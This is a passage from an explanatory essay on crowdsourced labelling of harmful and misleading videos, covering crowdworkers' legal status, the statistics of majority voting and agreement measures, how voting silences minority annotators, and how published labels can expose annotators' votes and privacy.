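US minimum wage law does little for crowdworkers because, as Díaz and colleagues explain, the Fair Labor Standards Act doesn't cover independent contractors, and platforms classify crowdworkers as contractors. Jung and colleagues were therefore not legally obliged to pay the federal minimum, but chose to use it as a standard.

European courts sometimes disregard that classification. In December 2020 Germany's Federal Labour Court ruled that a man who had done nearly 3,000 small jobs through a crowdworking platform in eleven months was the platform's employee. He checked how shops and petrol stations displayed products. The court found that the platform's system of ratings and rewards had led him to accept jobs continuously and follow detailed instructions. Someone who labels videos at home for many different requesters would have a weaker case, because no single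 organisation directs her work so closely.

The European Union's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, makes such claims easier to bring. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put it into national law. The directive applies to platforms that organise work done in the EU, wherever the platform is based, and covers online work as well as driving and deliveries. When the facts indicate that a platform directs and controls a worker, the law presumes that she is an employee unless the platform proves otherwise.

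The directive does not set a wage, but an employee is entitled to the national minimum wage in countries that have one. In Germany this is €13.90 an hour in 2026, or about 46 cents for a two-minute video. It is uncertain how many video annotators will benefit. On Mechanical Turk, the requester sets the price and judges the work, so Amazon could argue that it doesn't control the workers. The presumption of employment applies to the platform, and a university does not become an employer by posting a task.

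Some of the directive's protections also cover genuine contractors. If an automated system makes or supports a decision to suspend a worker's account or refuse her payment, the platform must give her written reasons, and she can ask a person to review the decision. This could help a worker if software flagged her as a cheat because she labelled several dead links in a row. It may not help if a researcher rejected her work by hand.

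None of this applies to annotators in Egypt, India or the United States. The International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for work, has been drafting a worldwide standard for platform work. In June 2025 its annual conference agreed that the standard should include a binding convention and scheduled the final round of negotiations for June 2026. A convention binds only the countries that ratify it. ILO conventions normally take effect a year after the second ratification, so even one adopted on schedule could not be in force by December 2026.

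## What does a majority vote do with disagreement?

Asking three crowdworkers instead of one about each video triples the wage bill and the number of viewings. Researchers accept this because they expect the extra answers to correct mistakes. Whether the extra answers do so depends on why the crowdworkers disagree.

### What three votes buy

Suppose a video either makes a false claim or doesn't, and each annotator has a probability p of labelling it correctly. If three annotators judge it independently, all three are right with probability p³, and exactly two are right with probability 3p²(1 − p). Adding these gives the chance that the majority is right:

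majority is right = 3p² − 2p³

Three annotators who are each right 70% of the time therefore produce a majority that is right 78.4% of the time. Five such annotators would reach 83.7%. But when each annotator is right less than half the time, the majority is less accurate than a single annotator. If a video fools most people, so that each annotator has a 40% chance of labelling it correctly, the majority has a 35.2% chance. With more than two labels, the formula gives the chance that at least two annotators pick the correct one. Otherwise, either two or more agree on a wrong label or all three differ.

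The gain depends on annotators making different mistakes, but they often make the same ones. Suppose annotators are right 95% of the time on half the videos and 45% of the time on the other half, where a speaker dressed as a doctor sounds convincing. The average annotator is right 70% of the time. The majority vote is right on 99.3% of the easy videos and 42.5% of the hard ones, or 70.9% overall, so the gain shrinks from 8.4 percentage points to less than one.

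Copying removes the gain completely. In the YouTube audit, Jung and colleagues caught two workers submitting identical answers. On any video they both labelled, those two would have formed a majority whatever the third worker answered.

The same problem arises when all the votes come from one model. For *MetaHarm*, Jo and Wojcieszak ran an April 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo three times on each video and took the majority answer. The runs agreed well, at 0.78 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. But they share the model's systematic errors, so the majority vote reduces random variation but not bias.

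### How to measure agreement

Two annotators who label most videos "not hateful" will often agree by luck. Fleiss' kappa, a common agreement coefficient for three or more annotators, corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Observed agreement is the share of annotator pairs who gave the same label to the same video. Chance agreement is how often two labels drawn at random from the whole dataset would match. Here is an invented example with five videos, each labelled by three annotators.

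| Video | "Hateful" votes | "Not hateful" votes | Pairs that agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0 | 3 of 3 |
| B | 0 | 3 | 3 of 3 |
| C | 2 | 1 | 1 of 3 |
| D | 0 | 3 | 3 of 3 |
| E | 1 | 2 | 1 of 3 |

Eleven of the 15 pairs agree, so observed agreement is 0.733. Six of the 15 votes (40%) are "hateful", so two random votes would match with probability 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52. Kappa is (0.733 − 0.52) ÷ 0.48, or 0.44.

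If all three annotators had called video A "not hateful", they would have agreed exactly as often as before. But only 20% of the votes would be "hateful", so chance agreement would rise to 0.68 and kappa would fall to 0.17. A low kappa can therefore mean that hateful videos are rare in the dataset, so researchers should publish the raw agreement and the mix of labels with it.

Other coefficients treat chance differently. Krippendorff's alpha, which Jo and Wojcieszak used, is close to Fleiss' kappa for data like these but also copes with missing answers. Randolph's kappa assumes that someone guessing would choose every label equally often, so it stays at 0.47 in both versions of the example. *Supporters and Skeptics* (Nguyen, Jain and colleagues, 2024) reports Randolph's kappa for experts' agreement on misinformation about mental health, with values of 0.81 for YouTube videos and 0.76 for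 BitChute videos. If the votes were split in the same proportions as the final labels, Fleiss' kappa would be about 0.58 for YouTube and 0.74 for BitChute, which reverses the order. The 0.81 is also on a different scale from the audit's Fleiss' kappa of 0.62, so the two can't be compared directly.

### Three studies, three results

| | Jung and colleagues | Papadamou and colleagues | Jo and Wojcieszak |
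|---|---|---|---|
| Choices | 7 labels | 3 labels | Harmful, harmless or unavailable |
| Agreement of three crowdworkers | Kappa 0.62 | Kappa 0.14, then 0.24 | Alpha 0.21 |
| When all three differed | First author decided (89 of 1,988 videos) | Researchers dropped the video (915) | No label |
| Majority compared with trained labellers | No figure | F1 of 0.92 | AUC of 0.52 |

Agreement in the audit was high for a task with seven labels. All three workers chose different labels for 4.5% of the videos, compared with about half if they had voted at random in the proportions of the final labels. But Jung and colleagues report accuracy only for the classifier, so readers can't tell how often the workers' majority was right.

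Papadamou and colleagues had three annotators label each video as science, pseudoscience or irrelevant. The annotators gave three different answers for 13.8% of the videos, compared with about 16% if they had voted at random in the proportions of the final labels. The researchers dropped these 915 videos, and kappa rose from 0.14 to 0.24. No annotator had changed an answer, and removing the videos with no agreement always raises average agreement, so the rise doesn't measure the quality of the remaining labels.

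After dropping the 915 videos without a majority label, about a seventh of the total, the researchers merged "science" and "irrelevant" into a single label, "other". With three original labels and three annotators, each dropped video must have had one vote for each label. If the researchers had merged the labels first, each of these videos would have had two votes for "other" and one for pseudoscience, and would have stayed in the dataset.

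Despite the low kappa, the majority labels scored an F1 of 0.92 against the first author's own labels for 600 videos from the final dataset. F1 combines precision (the share of videos given a label that deserve it) with recall (the share of videos deserving a label that get it), and 1 is perfect. The check left out the 915 hardest videos and rests on one person's judgement, but it suggests that many of the annotators' mistakes were independent and that voting cancelled them out.

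Jo and Wojcieszak hoped for the same effect. They acknowledge that agreement among their crowdworkers was low, but write that majority voting "partially mitigated" the variation between individuals. Their comparison of the crowdworkers with the trained students, whom they call domain experts, can be used to test this.

They report the result as an AUC, the area under a curve that plots correct alarms against false ones. It is the chance that a labeller ranks a randomly chosen harmful video above a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting as half. A perfect labeller scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5 on average. When the labels are yes or no, the AUC is the average of the share of harmful videos the labeller flags and the share of harmless videos she clears.

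The crowd's majority scored 0.52 and GPT-4-Turbo 0.70. Combined with the published totals, and assuming yes-or-no labels, these scores imply that the crowd called about 75% of the experts' harmful videos harmful, but also about 71% of their harmless ones. For GPT-4-Turbo, the shares were about 65% and 25%. The crowd's labels therefore gave almost no information about the experts' labels. Jo and Wojcieszak also report a second measure, based on precision and recall, on which the crowd scored 0.88. That score is less impressive than it sounds, because the experts considered about 82% of the videos harmful, and even someone who picked videos blindly and called them harmful would usually be right.

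If the workers' disagreements had been independent mistakes, voting should have worked far better. If two labels are equally common and workers err independently, each with the same probability p of being right, kappa equals (2p − 1)². An agreement of 0.21 then means that each worker is right about 73% of the time and the majority about 82%. If the experts were right 90% of the time, the majority would match them on about three quarters of the videos. The calculation is rough, partly because Jo and Wojcieszak don't say whether the 0.21 refers to the choice between harmful and harmless or to the kinds of harm. But an AUC of 0.52 is too far below three quarters for voting to have corrected much.

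The most likely explanation is that workers and experts were judging different things. The definition of harm included online gameplay and "top 10" clickbait. The experts, ten communication and media students, learned this definition in extensive training, while the workers got instructions and five test questions. The experts chose clickbait more often than any other harm, while the workers most often chose false information. A worker can judge a gaming video carefully and see nothing harmful in it, and asking two more workers like her won't bring the label closer to the experts' definition.

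The students' labels were also a weak standard. Most videos had only one, and where several students judged the same video, they agreed on hate and harassment only 59% of the time.

*MetaHarm*'s "ground truth" labels come from a second vote, among the student, the model and the crowd. All three agreed on 5,698 of the 19,422 videos. Whenever the student and the model disagreed, the crowd's label decided the result, although the crowd's labels were close to random when judged against the students'. Researchers who use the dataset would do better to rely on the unanimous labels or choose one source and explain why.

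The crowdworkers' agreement was almost the same in *MetaHarm* as in the filtered pseudoscience data, yet voting apparently worked in one study and failed in the other. Researchers can't tell from kappa or alpha whether voting has worked. They need to have people who understand the definition label a random sample without seeing the crowd's answers, and then compare those labels with the crowd's.

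### Who pays for a wrong label?

A vote that wrongly labels a video hateful harms the uploader, while a vote that misses a hateful video harms the people it attacks, and viewers too if a platform relies on the label. Majority voting treats these two errors as equally bad, but a requester can choose another rule. The table assumes three independent annotators who are each right 70% of the time.

| A video counts as hateful if | Harmless videos wrongly called hateful | Hateful videos missed |
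|---|---|---|
| At least one annotator says so | 65.7% | 2.7% |
| At least two say so | 21.6% | 21.6% |
| All three say so | 2.7% | 65.7% |

A researcher who intends to name uploaders should require all three votes and then have someone check the video again. One vote is enough to decide which videos a person looks at next, but not enough for a final label. *MexHat* nevertheless assigns final labels on one vote.

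Majority voting can also harm annotators in the minority, though the researcher who chooses it seldom suffers from its errors. Some requesters score workers by how often they match the majority, so someone who notices an insult that the others miss may lose access to future tasks.

### A false claim can be checked

When three annotators disagree about whether garlic cures COVID-19, at least one of them is wrong, and a requester can find out who by consulting the medical evidence. The vote count doesn't change the answer, so voting is useful here only as a cheap way to approximate what a careful check would find.

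Entry tests that are reasonable for labelling pseudoscience would be questionable elsewhere. In their study of pseudoscientific videos, Papadamou and colleagues admitted only people who labelled at least three of five test videos correctly, and noted that this favoured annotators with a scientific outlook over a conspiratorial one. A similar test for hateful videos would admit only people who already shared the requester's view of hate, and their agreement would then look like evidence that the view was right. *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?*, a study of how raters' identities affect their judgements of online comments, avoided this problem by leaving ambiguous examples about the groups it studied out of its 50 screening questions, so as not to tell raters the "right" answer.

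Some factual questions have no settled answer yet. Jung and colleagues counted videos about the pandemic's origins in Wuhan as neither supporting nor opposing misinformation. They repeated their main comparison twice, once without these videos and once counting them all as misinformation. Both times, South African searches still returned significantly more misinformation in the top ten results. This was a better response to uncertainty than a vote, because readers can see that the conclusion doesn't depend on who is right about the laboratory leak.

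### Offence depends on who is asked

Whether a joke is offensive can depend on the audience. For *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations*, Lee, Jung and colleagues (2023) had people in Australia, Britain, Singapore, South Africa and the United States label the same 1,580 online posts. Five people from each country judged each post, and the researchers took a separate majority vote for each country.

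The labels from all five countries matched on only 56.2% of the posts. Australia and Britain agreed most often, on 83.7%, and Singapore and South Africa least often, on 74%. Any two groups of five people will sometimes disagree, so Lee and colleagues 100,000 times formed random groups from all the annotators. These mixed groups agreed with one another more than the countries did on average, so nationality explains part of the disagreement.

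Annotators can disagree because some lack background knowledge, even when they share the same values. One post is a racist joke about trees in Harlem, which makes sense only to people who know that Harlem is a historically Black neighbourhood. Majorities in four countries called it hateful, but the South African majority didn't. Some of the South African annotators may not have understood the joke, in which case a sentence of background would help more than treating their answer as a different perspective. The posts were text, and a video's images and tone might make such jokes easier or harder to recognise.

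Low agreement can even be a sign that annotators are thinking harder. In *Activating the Annotator*, Munir, Mothilal and Ahmed (2026) asked 104 people to label ambiguous posts about immigration, religion or gender. Before labelling, 60 of them read a short story about a related dispute and talked with a chatbot about their own experience. The other 44 went straight to the posts. The first group rated the posts as more harmful (3.12 against 2.78 on a five-point scale) but agreed with one another less (an alpha of 0.07 against 0.11). They didn't write shorter reasons or spend less time on each post, so carelessness probably wasn't the cause.

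Both values are so low largely because Munir and colleagues wrote posts that people with different backgrounds would read differently. The conversation may also have suggested to people that the researchers wanted them to find harm, although that should have made their answers more alike. Their result doesn't justify an alpha of 0.21 in a study with clear definitions, but it does mean a requester can't treat low agreement on offensive videos as proof of bad work.

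### How voting silences a minority

Suppose a group makes up 10% of the available annotators, and its members recognise an insult that nobody else does. With p = 0.1, the formula from the start of this section gives a 2.8% chance that they hold a majority on a random panel of three. On another 24.3% of panels, the group has one member, whom the other two annotators outvote. The remaining 72.9% include nobody from the group.

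Adding annotators makes this worse. The group has a majority on only 0.9% of five-person panels. More votes bring the label closer to the opinion of the whole pool. Although this helps when the pool is right, it makes the label more likely to be wrong when only a minority can see the insult.

How much this matters depends on how differently groups judge. *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* used three pools of American raters: those who identified as African American, those who identified as LGBTQ, and a control pool who identified as neither. Five people from each pool rated each of 25,500 news comments, producing 382,500 sets of ratings.

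The average differences were small. The control pool's odds of calling a comment an attack on someone's identity were 6% lower than the African American pool's and 9% lower than the LGBTQ pool's. For threats, its odds were 29% and 18% lower. But the control pool was slightly more likely than the African American pool to call a comment an insult, and the two pools didn't differ significantly on toxicity in general.

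Averages hide disagreements about particular comments. On about 12% of comments, the control pool's average toxicity rating differed from the African American pool's by at least one point on a four-point scale, and it differed that much from the LGBTQ pool's about as often. Some of these differences are due to chance, since each average comes from only five people. But 71% of the comments with large differences mentioned an identity, compared with about 49% of those with no difference.

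These disagreements also went in both directions. Among the comments on which the control and African American pools differed most, the control pool rated 7.2% toxic and the African American pool 4.5%. Outsiders can miss a coded insult, but they can also mistake a community's ordinary way of talking for abuse. A vote dominated by outsiders may therefore miss attacks on a Black or gay uploader and also label her harmless video hateful.

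### Other ways to combine answers

#### Weighting by reliability

In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method for cases where observers disagree and nobody knows the correct answer. It starts with the majority labels and uses them to estimate how often each annotator makes each kind of mistake, such as calling a hateful video harmless. It then recalculates how probable each label is for each video, giving more weight to reliable annotators. It repeats both steps until the results stop changing.

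Weighting votes by annotators' accuracy can overturn a majority. Suppose one annotator who is right 90% of the time calls a video misleading, and two who are each right 60% of the time say it is not. If both labels were equally likely beforehand, the odds that the video is misleading are (0.9 ÷ 0.1) × (0.4 ÷ 0.6) × (0.4 ÷ 0.6) = 4 to 1, or 80%.

This method suits false claims, where there is a truth to estimate. It needs enough answers from each person, but Papadamou and colleagues' 992 annotators averaged only about 20 labels each. The basic version also assumes independent errors, so annotators who make the same mistake can look reliable. For offensive videos, the method can be worse than a simple vote. A Muslim annotator who keeps noticing insults that others miss will seem unreliable, and the method will give her answers less weight on every video.

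#### Keeping the spread of answers

A requester can instead use a label distribution, or soft label, which records that two of three annotators found a video hateful. A classifier trained on the majority label learns to predict with certainty that the video is hateful, while one trained on the distribution is penalised for that certainty. The usual penalty, cross-entropy, is 1.54 for a prediction of 99% hateful and 0.64 for a prediction of 67%.

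Soft labels also give readers more information about a disputed video, and saying that two of three annotators found it hateful is a milder accusation than calling it hateful. But three votes give a poor estimate of what the public thinks. If 30% of people would find a video hateful, a panel of three has a 34% chance of including none of them and a 22% chance of including at least two. A requester could start with three annotators and add more only where they disagree, but the extra annotators would be watching the most contested videos.

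#### Choosing whose judgement counts

A requester who accepts whoever takes the task decides by default whose sense of offence matters. She could report separate labels for each group, as Lee and colleagues did for countries. For videos that attack Muslims, she could give the final say to Muslim annotators who have agreed to watch them.

Gordon and colleagues (2022) developed a more elaborate version called jury learning. A model learns to predict how each annotator would label an item. The user chooses the make-up of a jury, such as six Muslims and six others, and the model predicts its verdict. This makes the choice of people explicit, and readers can change the jury to see whether the result changes. But the verdict is still a prediction made without any real Muslim juror seeing the video.

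Identity also predicts a person's views only roughly. In Munir and colleagues' study, people with direct experience of the topic, such as migrants judging posts about immigration, did not rate the posts as significantly more or less harmful than other people did. Munir and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Orlikowski and colleagues in which annotators' earlier labels predicted their new ones far better than their demographics did. A requester who trains a model on individual labels has to keep them, which creates a privacy risk.

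#### Expert review

For *Supporters and Skeptics*, three mental-health professionals watched 739 short videos in full, 20 a day. They scored whether the information about treatments was accurate, whether other claims matched medical consensus, and whether the speaker encouraged treatments supported by evidence. If an expert gave a video a negative score on any of these, that counted as a vote for misinformation, and each video got the label that at least two of the three experts chose.

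Replacing crowdworkers with experts still leaves disagreement to a majority vote, and it works well when the labels depend on factual knowledge. The professionals agreed most on information about treatments. Expert time is expensive, so it makes sense to let crowdworkers settle the clear cases and send the disputed ones to experts. The audit did this on a small scale when its first author decided the 89 tied videos.

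It is less clear who counts as an expert on offence. *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* cites a case in which a classifier trained on expert labels flagged Black-aligned tweets as sexist at nearly twice the rate of White-aligned ones. Training in gender studies or law may help someone apply a definition consistently, but it doesn't show that the definition is fair.

### The case for a single label

A single label for each video gives an audit something to count when it compares two countries, and it lets a platform decide whether to remove the video or leave it up. When labellers are asked whether a video breaks a written rule, disagreement usually means that someone has misread the rule or that the rule is unclear, so it makes sense to look for one answer.

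Clear labels also train better classifiers. For *Agreeing to Disagree*, Leonardelli, Menini and colleagues (2021) had five crowdworkers judge whether each of 10,753 tweets was offensive. They then trained classifiers on 900 tweets at a time and tested them on tweets with all levels of agreement.

| Training tweets | F1 |
|---|---|
| 900 on which all five agreed | 0.75 |
| 900 that split four to one | 0.73 |
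| 900 that split three to two | 0.64 |
| The same split tweets with random labels | 0.51 |
| All 2,700 | 0.75 |

The 900 unanimous tweets worked as well as all 2,700 together, so a requester who only wants a classifier could collect fewer labels and concentrate on clear cases. This would also reduce how much annotators have to see. But labels decided by three-to-two votes did much better than random ones, so even a narrow majority contains some information.

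Leaving disputed cases out of the test, however, makes a classifier look more accurate than it is. One trained on the best combination of tweets scored 0.86 on unanimous test tweets and 0.57 on tweets that split annotators three to two. Papadamou and colleagues removed the 915 most disputed videos before testing their classifier, so the 0.79 accuracy they report is probably too high for YouTube as a whole.

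Annotators split three to two on about 28% of the tweets in the study, but Leonardelli and colleagues had deliberately chosen many that they expected to be difficult. They estimate a share of about 12% for the 400,000 tweets they started from. If offensive videos are similar, a single label would be adequate for most of them, and the problem is what to do with a sizeable minority.

When labellers disagree about a video, researchers can publish the vote count with the majority label. They can also calculate their main result both from majority labels and from individual votes. If 300 videos each receive one vote for "hateful" and two against, none is hateful by majority vote, even though a third of all votes were for "hateful". An audit that reports only the majority result leaves out those 300 votes.

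## Does publishing only the majority label keep annotators anonymous?

Publishing vote counts and individual answers shows readers where annotators disagreed, but it also reveals more about the annotators. Jung and colleagues published only the final label for each video, and conclude in their ethics checklist that this shares no identifiable information about the annotators.

A file with only the majority label for each video contains no names, worker IDs or separate answers, and a reader can't tell whether the same person judged two videos. But a reader with outside information can still use a final label to guess how one person voted.

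### What one label gives away

Suppose three annotators each choose between "hateful" and "not hateful", and an observer knows that a certain woman was one of them. He assumes that every vote was equally likely to go either way. The majority label differs from her vote only if both of the others voted against her, which has a probability of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The label therefore matches her vote with probability 0.75, whereas a guess made without it would be right with probability 0.5.

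| What else the observer knows | Chance that the label matches her vote |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 75% |
| One other vote, which matches the label | 67% |
| One other vote, which differs from the label | 100% |
| Both other votes, which agree with each other | 50% |
| Both other votes, which differ from each other | 100% |

An annotator knows her own vote, so if she labelled a video harmless and later sees it published as hateful, she knows that the other two annotators both labelled it hateful.

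Even odds are a convenient assumption. If each annotator had a 30% chance of calling the video hateful, a "hateful" label would raise the observer's estimate of the chance that this woman called it hateful from 30% to 71%, and a "not hateful" label would lower it to 19%.

Publishing the vote count as well doesn't improve the observer's guesses on average, but it shows him which ones are certain to be right. A three-to-nothing count reveals all three votes, and if each vote were equally likely to go either way, a quarter of videos would have such a count. Other voting rules can also reveal votes with certainty. *MexHat*, the dataset of Mexican clips, keeps the harsher of two annotators' labels, so if a clip has the mildest label, both annotators must have chosen it.

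The YouTube audit used seven labels, and its workers agreed much more often than coin tosses would. If the workers' videos had the same mix of labels as the whole human-labelled set, the audit's kappa of 0.62 and 89 three-way splits imply that a worker's answer matched the majority label about 86% of the time. That is higher than the 75% expected from coin tosses, but it doesn't necessarily mean less privacy, because most of the answers are easy to guess without the dataset. Anyone who watches a video promoting the 5G theory can predict that a careful worker marked it as supporting misinformation. The label reveals something personal mainly when reasonable people would disagree, as they often do about offensive videos.

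Publishing only the final label does not hide an annotator's answer when only one person chose that label. The audit's first author alone chose 38% of the human labels, and readers know who that is. An author can reasonably accept this exposure, but the ten students who labelled *MetaHarm* had less say in the design, and for most videos the "expert" label is a single student's answer.

### Who could know enough?

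An observer needs to know which videos a person labelled to infer their answers from the majority labels, and hardly anyone knows this about a crowdworker. If someone knows only that a woman labelled 15 of the audit's 1,988 crowdsourced videos, the chance that she labelled any particular one is less than 1%. Her partner might see a video on her screen, but he could probably see her answer too, without needing the published label.

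Finding out who took part is easier. Jung and colleagues posted their entry test and task on a public Reddit forum for Mechanical Turk workers and in a Slack channel, and their paper quotes two of the replies verbatim, one of them from someone who had evidently tried the test. If that reply was on Reddit, a reader may be able to find the username by searching for the wording. The username wouldn't show whether the person passed or which videos they labelled, but it would reveal more than a reader would expect from the checklist. Paraphrasing the replies, as Zhao and colleagues did with their uploaders' words, would have prevented such a search.

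The risk is greater in a small team, where students know who their fellow annotators are and may discuss difficult videos. A colleague may also know which videos someone labelled over several weeks, and can then look for a pattern. Suppose a student labelled 40 videos about Islam and never called one hateful, while the other two votes on each video were coin tosses. The final label would be "not hateful" on about 30 of the 40, compared with about 20 if she had voted at random too, and that gap is too large to put down to luck.

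Votes on religion or politics can have consequences outside the study. Albadi and colleagues' annotators judged religious videos while living mainly in Egypt and Algeria. A relative or an official there might take a vote to label a sermon against atheists "hateful" as a sign of unbelief. Even a wrong guess can do harm. An observer who relies on the 75% figure will be wrong about one person in four, who may be unable to prove how she voted.

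### What the requester keeps

The published file is usually a small extract from the requester's records. Jung and colleagues needed each worker's answers to calculate kappa, and they must have been able to link answers to workers, because they rejected the work of the two who had copied. The annotators were therefore not anonymous to the research team, even if it identified them only by a code, and the team could only promise to keep their answers confidential.

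The checklist also includes a question about how researchers store their data, which Jung and colleagues answer by describing the majority vote. They give no date for deleting the workers' records. They were more careful with the people whose internet connections their bots used, and deleted all those IP addresses after the experiment. They could have answered the storage question with a similar statement about worker IDs.

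Written reasons can identify people even after a requester has removed the IDs. The audit required reasons of at least ten characters, and even one as short as "I'm a nurse" reveals the writer's occupation. Munir and colleagues required at least 50 words for each post and invited annotators to explain how their own lives had affected their reading. In a subsample of 240 reasons, people who had first talked with the chatbot drew on their own experience or knowledge in 51%, compared with 21% for the others. Such reasons are more useful to researchers studying disagreement, but also more likely to identify the writer. Munir and colleagues removed the Prolific IDs from their released data and say they review the reasons and personal stories for identifying details before publication, though a reviewer will catch the name of a town more easily than a distinctive writing style.

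### The worker ID that led to a shopping profile

Requesters on Mechanical Turk knew each worker by a 14-character ID. In *Mechanical Turk is Not Anonymous* (2013), Matt Lease and eight colleagues showed that this ID could reveal who the worker was, contrary to what many people assumed, because Amazon used the same ID for the person's other activity on its site. A web search for an ID often turned up the worker's product reviews and wish lists, and in many cases their real name and photograph, according to UT Austin News' *Amazon's Online Workforce Not So Anonymous After All* (2013). The ID is also part of the web address of a person's public Amazon profile, according to Iowa State University's *MTurk guidance*.

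Lease (2013) announced the finding on a mailing list, where he advised researchers not to post worker IDs online and noted that some workers had asked them not to. His co-authors included Tanushree Mitra, apparently the same researcher who later co-wrote the YouTube audit. If so, the audit's team had a particularly good reason to leave the IDs out.

Amazon told Lease that it was unlikely to break the link and would probably try to make workers more aware of it. It is unclear whether the company ever changed the IDs. In *Anonymizing MTurk WorkerIDs*, the blogger psadil says he searched for his own ID and found nothing, but he had only briefly been a worker. CloudResearch's *Anonymize Mechanical Turk Worker IDs* describes a partial remedy, a tool that replaces each ID in the requester's spreadsheet with a code. The requester can still use the code to pay a bonus or keep someone from taking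 the same study twice.

Amazon permanently closed the whole marketplace on 30 September 2026, according to Amazon Mechanical Turk's *Closure FAQs* (2026), so new studies have to recruit elsewhere. The closure does not remove worker IDs from spreadsheets that requesters downloaded or datasets they posted years ago. Researchers who still hold such files should replace the IDs with random codes, or delete them if nobody still needs to link a worker's answers.

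### What the platform can see

A platform knows more about workers than the requester does, since it has to pay them. Amazon required each American worker on Mechanical Turk to complete a tax interview (Amazon Mechanical Turk, *Important updates on MTurk marketplace integrity, Worker identity and Requester tools*). Recent complaints against another platform allege much closer observation of workers.

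On 27 October 2026 the European privacy group noyb filed five complaints in France, Italy, the Netherlands and Austria against the American company Scale AI, whose Outlier platform pays freelancers to write prompts for AI systems and rank the systems' answers. noyb's *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers* (2026) puts the number of freelancers at more than 900,000 and alleges that the company's tracking and biometric checks violate European data protection law.

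According to Bot Mutiny's *Noyb Files Five Complaints Against Scale AI Over Alleged Surveillance* (2026), which summarises a Reuters report, the complaints allege that up to 19 trackers monitor people while they work, including by recording their keystrokes and mouse movements every few seconds. DiPLab, a research collective in Paris, found that someone could reconstruct a video of the whole session from the resulting file. Workers also have to send identity documents and a video of their face to Persona, a verification company, and the complaints describe these checks as invasive and repeated without explanation. Rijo's *Scale AI faces 5 GDPR complaints over tracking of Outlier AI trainers* (2026) reports an allegation that advertising trackers from TikTok, LinkedIn and Facebook also ran while people worked. According to EconoTimes' *noyb Files Five EU Privacy Complaints Over Scale AI's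 Outlier Platform* (2026), noyb also accuses the company of not answering requests for data.

Scale AI rejected the allegations the next day. It said that it discloses its practices and that contributors agree to them (Popular AI, 2026, *The people training AI say they're being surveilled*). As of 3 November, regulators had not established any wrongdoing.

The company's reply is a better defence against the charge that it tracked workers secretly than against the charge that it tracked them too much. Under the GDPR, consent counts only if people give it freely, and a worker who must accept tracking to get paid may not have much choice. Scale AI could argue that it has another legal basis, such as preventing fraud. Platforms do need to catch people who share accounts or submit automated answers. The regulators would then have to decide whether the company needs a near-continuous recording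 for that purpose, given that Jung and colleagues caught their two copyists just by comparing answers.

The complaints concern one company, and the tasks noyb describes are not video labelling. But a recording like the one DiPLab describes, made during a labelling session, could show which label the worker chose and whether she changed her mind. The recording would exist even if the requester published nothing. Before choosing a platform, a requester should therefore ask what it records during a task and how long it keeps the recordings, and include the answers in the consent text.

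### The case for releasing separate answers

Keeping only the majority label protects annotators partly by discarding the votes of those in the minority. In *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets*, Prabhakaran, Mostafazadeh Davani and Díaz (2021) compared individual annotators' labels with the merged labels in existing datasets and found that the merged labels represented some people and groups better than others. They recommend that researchers release each annotator's labels, along with demographic information and an account of how they recruited the annotators and assigned the work.

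One reason to keep the annotators' separate answers is that they can be used to compute a majority label but can't be recovered from it. A later researcher who doubts the voting rule, or suspects that the annotators missed a coded insult, can check only if the separate answers still exist. Otherwise, she has to ask new people to watch the hateful videos.

This argument is strong for hateful and offensive videos but weaker for misleading ones, because a later researcher can check the claim and a vote count is usually enough to show which videos were difficult.

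The case for releasing demographic information is weaker, because demographics predict an individual's labels poorly. But without this information, nobody can find out whether the people outvoted on anti-Muslim videos were mostly Muslims. A requester interested in that question could release only annotators' religion, and not their age, sexuality or income.

Even one characteristic can identify someone, because the annotators whose minority views researchers most want to keep are often few. Munir and colleagues' 104 annotators came from 23 countries of birth, and 49 had migrated to the country where they lived. If a dataset listed country of birth, some of the migrants would probably be the only annotator from their country.

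Researchers have settled this conflict in different ways.

| Study | What others can get | How they get it |
|---|---|---|
| Jung and colleagues | Final labels | Public download, under a licence that allows almost any reuse |
| Leonardelli and colleagues | Labels and the level of agreement among five workers | On request |
| Munir and colleagues | Study data without Prolific IDs | Public download |

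Leonardelli and colleagues studied disagreement about offensive tweets, so a majority label alone would have been useless to them. They needed only the level of agreement on each tweet, which doesn't link one worker's answers across tweets. On the 42% of tweets where all five workers agreed, the level of agreement reveals how each worker voted, but only to someone who knows who the five were. Munir and colleagues' study depended on what each person had written, so they had more to protect and relied on removing identifying details.

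### What each safeguard costs

| Safeguard | What others can still see | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| A random code for each annotator | All of one person's answers, linked together | Very little work |
| A new code for each batch | One person's answers within a batch | Nobody can follow an annotator's judgement across batches |
| Broad demographic groups | Differences between large groups | Differences within those groups disappear |
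| Restricted access | Everything, but only for approved researchers | Delay, and someone has to handle requests for years |
| Randomly changed answers | Approximate totals | The study needs more labels |

Requesters should at least replace each worker ID with a truly random code. Some researchers instead run the ID through a hash function, which turns it into a string of apparently meaningless characters. But anyone who has a list of real IDs and knows the function can hash them all and look for matches, unless the researcher has also mixed in a secret key.

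Even a random code does not protect an annotator whose colleagues know which videos she labelled. If each video has three annotators, a colleague who knows one of her videos can narrow her code to three. A second video usually narrows it to one, unless the same three people labelled a whole batch together. Once he knows her code, he can read every answer she gave.

Changing the code for each batch limits what he learns. In the audit, where batches contained 15 videos, he would find at most 15 answers even if she had labelled 150 videos. But researchers could no longer weight annotators by their reliability across the dataset or train a model to predict how each one would vote, because both methods need many answers from the same person.

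Broad demographic groups protect anonymity only if the requester considers how they combine. Five religious categories, four age bands, two genders and five countries give 200 combinations, more than the 151 annotators in Albadi and colleagues' study. Two religious categories and two age bands give only four combinations, with an average of about 38 people in each. But if the religious categories are "Muslim" and "other", nobody can compare Sunni and Shia annotators, which may be the most interesting comparison in a study of sectarian videos. Even a large group reveals its members' votes if they all voted the same way.

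Restricted access preserves the most scientific value. The requester can ask researchers to explain what they need and promise not to identify anyone. This doesn't stop a dishonest person, and somebody must still answer requests long after the students who built the dataset have left. Requests sent to a university archive are more likely to be answered then than those sent to a researcher's email address.

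Adding noise means changing some answers at random before releasing them. Suppose the requester reverses each vote with probability 0.2. An observer who finds a woman's vote in the file can't be sure it is really hers, but researchers can still estimate the true share of "hateful" votes:

true share = (published share − 0.2) ÷ 0.6

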